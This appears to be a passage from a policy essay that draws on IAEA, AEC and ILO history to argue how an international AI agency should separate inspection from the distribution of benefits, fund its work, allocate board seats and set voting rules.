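The IAEA limits the conflict between promoting and policing nuclear technology partly by keeping the funding for each largely separate. Every member must pay an assessed contribution to the regular budget, which funds most safeguards work. Aid projects depend mostly on voluntary contributions. Members pay these into a Technical Cooperation Fund, against targets that the agency sets, and may give extra money for particular projects. The regular budget also pays the staff who manage the aid, but it lists their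 work and nuclear verification as separate programmes.

The agency's revenue fell from €724.1 million in 2024 to €708.2 million in 2025, according to the G77 (2026), the main group of developing countries at the United Nations. Voluntary contributions, which made up 34.7% of the 2025 total, fell by 5.1% to about €246 million. This accounts for roughly €13 million of the €16 million drop in revenue. Verification usually takes more than a third of the regular budget, the largest share of any programme. The Technical Cooperation Fund's recent targets have been between €90 million and €100 million a year.

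The G77 complains that technical cooperation still lacks "sufficient, assured and predictable" resources. The EU also supports technical cooperation, but stresses that safeguards are a legal obligation and will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows. Both concerns are reasonable, since the agency has to carry out inspections even if a donor pays late, and it is hard for hospitals to plan cancer treatment around donations that may shrink.

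Governments have often settled such disputes with package deals. In 2003, IAEA members agreed to the agency's first substantial budget increase in over 15 years, mainly for safeguards, and also agreed to raise the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund. The bargain also affects how much each member owes, because the IAEA calculates contributions for safeguards separately from those for the rest of its regular budget. This method has long let poorer members pay less towards inspections.

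None of this suggests that inspectors go easy on countries that receive aid. But because members bargain over the budgets for inspections and aid together, they find it hard to increase one without the other. That would matter more for AI, because the number of large data centres could double while governments were still negotiating a package.

At the IAEA, safeguards and technical cooperation are separate departments, each under its own deputy director general, and inspectors keep what they learn about a state confidential. This separation has not removed every risk from the aid programme. A 2009 report by the GAO, the US audit office, found that US government experts had reviewed 1,565 proposed aid projects between 1998 and 2006 and thought 43 carried some proliferation risk. The IAEA approved 34 of those. The risk may have been slight in most cases, but an aid department still needs advice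 from people who understand weapons.

The IAEA also has an easier conflict to manage than the AEC did. Its inspectors check where nuclear material goes, not whether a reactor is safe enough to run. A promoter of nuclear power can welcome good safeguards, since they make customers and neighbours trust the technology more. An AI agency that tested frontier models would be more like the AEC in this respect, because it would have to judge the product itself, and an unfavourable result could delay something it wanted to share.

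### Promoting AI and distributing its benefits

An AI agency could avoid part of this conflict by distributing AI's benefits without promoting its use. A promoter wants more people to use AI, whereas a distributor wants people to get a fair share of whatever good it does. If a district had too few nurses, a promoter would offer its clinics an AI service. A distributor could do the same, but it could also pay for more nurses if that helped patients more, and it could succeed even if nobody in the district used AI.

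How an agency is funded matters as much as how its duty is worded. An agency funded by a 1% levy on AI companies' revenue would receive $2 billion a year if that revenue were $200 billion. A safety pause that cut revenue by a fifth would cost the agency $400 million, so the people deciding on the pause would also be deciding on their colleagues' budgets. The Windfall Clause would create a similar link to companies' profits. Contributions based on each member's national income would avoid such a link.

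Distribution would still leave some conflicts. An agency that supplied access to models would depend on the companies that made them, and might hesitate to fail a model at inspection if 50 health ministries were using it. It could reduce this dependence by buying from several developers and keeping an open-weight model as a backup. Managers could still neglect inspection, and members could still bargain over the two budgets. Giving cash would create the least conflict, but it would give inspectors no information.

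### Four safeguards compared

Governments that did not want wholly separate bodies could still build protections into a single agency.

| Safeguard | What it prevents best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate departments | Aid work crowding out inspection | Staff may stop sharing useful information |
| Separate funding | Managers spending safety money on promotion | Members can still trade one budget against the other |
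| Independent inspectors | Pressure from managers and companies | Governments can appoint weak leaders |
| Published findings | An agency hiding bad results | Some findings contain commercial or military secrets |

Separate departments are the easiest to create, but the Minerals Management Service shows that they offer little protection against political pressure from above. An AI agency could limit the loss of information that separation causes by requiring its computing service to report only a few defined warning signs, such as a training run above an agreed size.

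Separate funding would have stopped the US Atomic Energy Commission from moving safety money to the breeder reactor. An AI agency should fund inspection from assessed contributions, using a formula that raises them as the number of large data centres grows, so that members would not need to negotiate a new package deal every year. Some assessed money should also fund benefits, because the countries that joined for them would otherwise have reason to resist the inspection budget.

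Inspectors need fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but formal independence can have little effect if governments choose the leaders for their views. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. After President Ronald Reagan appointed a pro-industry lawyer as its general counsel, the number of lawsuits it brought fell almost at once, and it rose just as abruptly when the lawyer left. Outside experts are not enough either if they can only advise, as the dispute over the AEC's breeder reactor showed.

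Congress responded to that dispute in 1957 by requiring the panel to publish its reports on reactor applications. This made it harder for the AEC to overrule its experts quietly. But the rule did not cover raw research results, so the AEC could still try to hide the failed cooling tests 14 years later. An AI agency's publication rule should therefore cover safety test results as well as final decisions. Inspectors, rather than the managers of the benefit programme, should decide what to withhold for security reasons. They could give the full results to a small group of cleared officials from several countries and publish a shorter version by a fixed deadline, even if the model had failed its tests and clinics were already using it.

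## Who would govern the organisation, and by what right?

Suppose inspectors find that a model has failed its safety tests while 50 health ministries are using it. Somebody has to decide whether the ministries may go on, and those that lose the service will ask why they should accept the decision. An organisation has legitimacy if it has the right to make such decisions, so that even the losers have good reason to comply. That right can rest on several things:

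- *consent*, because states agreed to join and to follow the rules;
- *voice*, because the people who bear the consequences can influence the decision;
- *fair procedure*, because the organisation follows known rules and applies them to everyone alike;
- *good results*, because it actually reduces danger and delivers benefits.

Effectiveness and consent can conflict. Roehrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. Inspectors who could enter any American or Chinese data centre unannounced would probably make the world safer than inspectors who needed an invitation, but neither government has consented to unannounced inspections.

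Fair procedures can also leave people without representation. In 1961 the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has one vote, approved two more seats on the Board to better represent Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. At the same meeting, without breaking any rules, it elected no African country to the Board. India's delegate called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the Board's membership. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without votes, which a few members criticised as "second-class membership".

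### How the IAEA fills its Board

The IAEA's Board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which under the IAEA Statute includes the production of source materials such as uranium. If any of the eight areas into which the Statute divides the world has no state among the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. This currently adds three states, for a total of 13 designated members.

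The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members for two-year terms. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific. The last two seats rotate among areas. An elected state cannot serve two terms in a row, but the Board can designate the same state every year. In 1969 the United States called the designated states "de facto permanent members".

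Every Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds.

The Statute gives no method for measuring "most advanced". In 1988 a working group compared six criteria for allocating seats: the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source materials, and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single one was futile. An expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on which criteria should count but not on how much weight to give each.

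Mayhew's account suggests this was because governments tended to favour the criteria that helped them. In 1977 the United States wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography. Bangladesh objected that this was a new definition of fair geographical distribution that "relied on abundance of technical knowledge". Niger, a uranium producer, thought it absurd that regions with so much of the world's uranium should struggle to be heard.

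Africa's representation on the IAEA's Board has worsened since 1977, when the continent had 23% of the agency's members and 15% of the Board's seats. It now has about 50 of the 182 members, or 27%, and five of the 35 seats, or 14%. Niger and Togo won two of those seats in 2025 (NEI Magazine, *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*), and Angola and Nigeria won two in 2026 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026). The fifth is a designated seat that normally goes to South Africa.

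The rules are very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43, but two-thirds of all members must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Eight states accepted it between 2017 and 2025, about one a year. At that rate the amendment will never take effect, because new states keep joining the agency and the number required has grown by more than one a year since 2007.

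Some members of the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot stand for election to its board because no area group has admitted them. Kazakhstan, which hosts the agency's fuel bank, tried for more than 30 years to join a group and succeeded only after it threatened to compete with the Philippines for a seat in 2025. Twelve members still have no group. Governments founding an AI agency should therefore assign every member to a group from the start, and make the distribution of seats expire unless members renew it.

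### The same rule applied to AI

If an AI agency copied the IAEA's rule and areas, and measured how advanced a country was by the AI computing power on its territory, the United States and China would take the first two places. The other names in this table are illustrative guesses, and the table assumes that every country joins.

| Area | Designated states | Elected seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
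| North America | United States | 0 | 1 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 | 6 |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, Germany | 4 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 | 5 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2 | 5 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia | 1 | 2 |
| Far East | China, Japan, South Korea | 1 | 4 |
| Moving between areas | – | 2 | 2 |
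| Total | 14 | 22 | 36 |

Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Malaysia would each get a seat as the most advanced state in an area with no state in the top ten. Canada would have no seat and could not win one, because North America has no elected seats.

The rule would guarantee permanent seats to the United States and China, which dominate AI computing. But they would have only two of the 36 votes, so the others could outvote them on every question.

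A different measure would change which countries got seats. If the agency counted chips by owner instead of location, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might lose their seats, since foreign companies own or rent much of what is built there. Canada might take one of those seats. A measure based on chipmaking, the nearest equivalent to producing uranium, would bring in the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines. Taiwan would rank near the top, but it is not a UN member and China would oppose giving it a seat. A measure based on population would favour Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, and would come closest to representing the people affected.

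Using computing power as the measure would also reward a government with a seat for building more of what the agency was supposed to control.

### Three voting rules

A fair distribution of seats doesn't settle how much each vote should count. In a hypothetical agency with 150 members, the United States pays 35% of the budget, China pays 20%, twenty other wealthy states together pay 35%, and the remaining 128 states together pay 10%.

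| Voting rule | The United States and China together | The 128 poorer states together |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, with a simple majority | Cannot pass or block anything | Can pass anything |
| Votes in proportion to contributions, with a simple majority | Can pass anything | Cannot pass or block anything |
| Double majority: 60% of members, who also pay 60% of contributions | Can block but not pass | Can block but not pass |

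*One state, one vote* would attract countries without frontier AI, and the Council of China's organisation, WAICO, already uses it. It would probably keep the United States out of an agency with real powers, since an administration that rejects global governance is unlikely to let 128 other countries limit American training runs. Equal votes also do not guarantee decisions. According to RIA Novosti, Russia's mission in Vienna said that the IAEA's General Conference failed to adopt any of its five usual resolutions in September 2026. Most of the Conference's decisions need only a simple majority, so the voting rule alone does not explain the failure.

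*Votes weighted by contribution* would reassure the leading states, as they did at Intelsat. Poorer states might still join if they needed the benefits enough. Nearly every country belongs to the International Monetary Fund, although the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and can block the most important decisions, which need 85%. But an agency that told countries what they could build would ask more of them than a lender does, and many would see little point in joining if they could never affect its decisions.

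*A double majority* gives both groups some protection. The Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer has seven committee members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. In the imaginary AI agency, the United States could not block a decision alone, because the other members pay 65% of the budget. It would need the support of China or several wealthy allies.

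A double majority makes deadlock more likely, so the default when members cannot agree matters a great deal. Deadlock favours the leading states if companies may train a model unless the agency stops them, and the most cautious members if companies must wait for the agency's approval. The United States and China would probably insist on the first rule. An agency could avoid some of these fights by letting members vote on budgets and general standards while inspectors decided whether a particular model had met those standards.

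### Access in return for a promise not to build

Critics of a dual mandate object that no voting rule can make the bargain equal. Poorer countries would get access to the technology in return for promising not to build its most powerful form, while the leading states would keep that form for themselves. The treaty would therefore make a temporary lead permanent in law.

India made this objection to the IAEA before the agency existed. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, the physicist Homi Bhabha argued that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help. A more advanced state could accept inspection of its assisted projects and use what it learned in a separate, uninspected programme. He also opposed giving the agency broad control over the plutonium that assisted reactors produced. The final text let states keep what they needed for peaceful work under safeguards.

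Earlier that year, in the group that drafted the Statute, India's delegate had warned that a few industrial countries would probably dominate the Board as well. He said this would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India then received a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced country in South Asia. India kept opposing the system, so the seat did not settle its complaint about unequal duties.

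The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the inequality more explicit by recognising only five nuclear powers, which promised in return to negotiate on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must complete such negotiations, but the nuclear powers have never negotiated a treaty to give up their weapons. Partly out of frustration, 122 states voted in 2017 for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

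The nuclear powers can point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, though this is probably due more to the end of the Cold War than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's other members gave up much of their leverage in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended and they agreed to extend it indefinitely instead of making each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

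An unequal AI treaty could do more economic damage than an unequal nuclear one. A country can become rich without nuclear weapons, but one that gives up frontier AI might fall further behind every year if the leading countries used their systems to design better products and better AI. Shared access would reduce the gap, but the leading countries would still decide what to share.

Supporters of such a bargain reply that unequal terms can be worth accepting if the alternative is worse. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gains something if its neighbours do the same, even while five distant powers keep theirs. Most countries would also give up little, since they cannot train a frontier model. Without an agreement, they could face the same dangers with no access to the technology and no international inspections.

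Gaining protection and avoiding exclusion are good reasons for a small country to sign, but weaker reasons to call the terms fair. The leading states help create the danger they offer protection from, and they can make exclusion worse by restricting exports. A government that signs because it has no better choice has consented only in a limited sense, and may leave as soon as its position improves.

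The objection is much weaker if the treaty regulates conduct instead of naming privileged countries. Any state could train a frontier model if it met the same standards for security and testing. Inspectors would visit American and Chinese sites first because the largest training runs take place there. Few countries could afford to train such a model soon, but the treaty would not bar the others from doing so later. The treaty could also lapse after a fixed term unless most members without frontier AI voted to renew it, which would give the countries leading in AI a reason to keep their promises.

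### What smaller states asked for in 2026

Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, hosted the November summit where Guterres proposed his risk framework. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reports. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, she also argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

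She argues that the ability to judge AI matters more than a vote on it. A delegate who cannot tell whether a test result is sound has to rely on an ally's advice, even if the voting rule is fair. The summit accordingly called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks in the Global South, and for more investment there from governments, companies and foundations.

The word "build" could cause trouble in a negotiation because the summit's call for human control of frontier models might mean limits on who can build them. The demands to build and to control are compatible if small states mainly want to make modest systems for their own languages and public services, but they would conflict if a strict cap such as Miotti's covered those systems too.

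Small countries do not all want the same thing. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's government also wanted AI's benefits shared more evenly, but it drew attention to its president's joint appeal with Norway's prime minister for control of frontier models. Finland already has universities and companies that can assess AI, so it has less need to ask for training.

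African governments have no single plan for governing AI. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement, which reserves no seats for advanced states. The African Union has asked since 2005 for two permanent seats on the UN Security Council, with the same veto as the existing permanent members. It would therefore probably resist an AI board on which only the most advanced states could stay indefinitely.

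Guterres has supported the demand for a voice. In Shanghai in July he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In Barbados he said that countries exposed to the technology should have a say in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). But a seat could mean different things. Every IAEA member has one at the General Conference, but the smaller Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement.

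Members of the UN's scientific panel sit as individuals, so they can raise harms that governments would prefer to ignore. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel, in its preliminary report, stressed the urgent need for guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. If a government uses AI to watch its critics, giving that government a vote does not help the critics. An agency would need another way to hear from them, such as a complaints office that accepted evidence from individuals.

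### Companies and the labour model

Companies own most frontier AI, but only states and international organisations normally sign treaties. Governments can make their companies admit inspectors, but would still have to decide how much say to give the companies. An agency that excluded companies might write rules its inspectors could not apply, but giving companies votes would let them help decide their own obligations. At the Barbados summit, Guterres warned that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", allAfrica reports.

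The International Labour Organization has given private groups votes since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each votes separately, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own government. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and governments have only half of the delegates, so they usually need support from employers or workers. The convention then binds only the countries that ratify it.

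Writing on Völkerrechtsblog, Huang proposes a council modelled on the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, AI developers and affected communities would have an equal voice. Governments in the ILO have as many votes as employers and workers combined, although Huang describes the three groups as having one vote each. Huang's council would therefore give governments a smaller share than the ILO does, but it would only advise.

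The ILO model would be hard to copy for AI. Almost every country has employers and workers, but very few have a frontier developer. Togo would have no obvious person to represent developers, while the American delegate might come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are rivals. If only countries with frontier companies filled the developers' seats, the United States and China would gain extra influence.

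Choosing people to speak for affected communities would be even harder. Workers have trade unions, whose members elect leaders and can remove them. No common organisation represents patients whose hospital uses a faulty model, translators who lose their jobs and people whom the police wrongly identify. Governments or charities would have to choose delegates for these groups, and might choose people who shared their own views. Even the International Labour Organization receives complaints that some workers' delegates really represent their governments.

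The ILO includes employers and workers in its Governing Body, but it still reserves seats for powerful states, similar to the IAEA's designated seats. The body has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, and ten of the government seats belong permanently to states of "chief industrial importance". In 1986 members adopted an amendment to abolish those ten seats, but it had not taken effect by 2025.

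An agency could instead impose duties on companies without giving them votes. The World Health Organization does this under its 2011 framework for pandemic influenza. Vaccine makers that want virus samples from its laboratory network sign contracts promising to supply some of their vaccines or other help in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay towards its costs. An AI agency could require a developer to sign a contract before selling models through its programme. The developer might promise independent testing, prompt incident reports and a fixed amount of cheap access for poorer members. Companies could comment on draft standards and correct technical mistakes, but governments would take the final vote. The contract would bind only companies that wanted the agency's business, so national law would still have to cover the rest.
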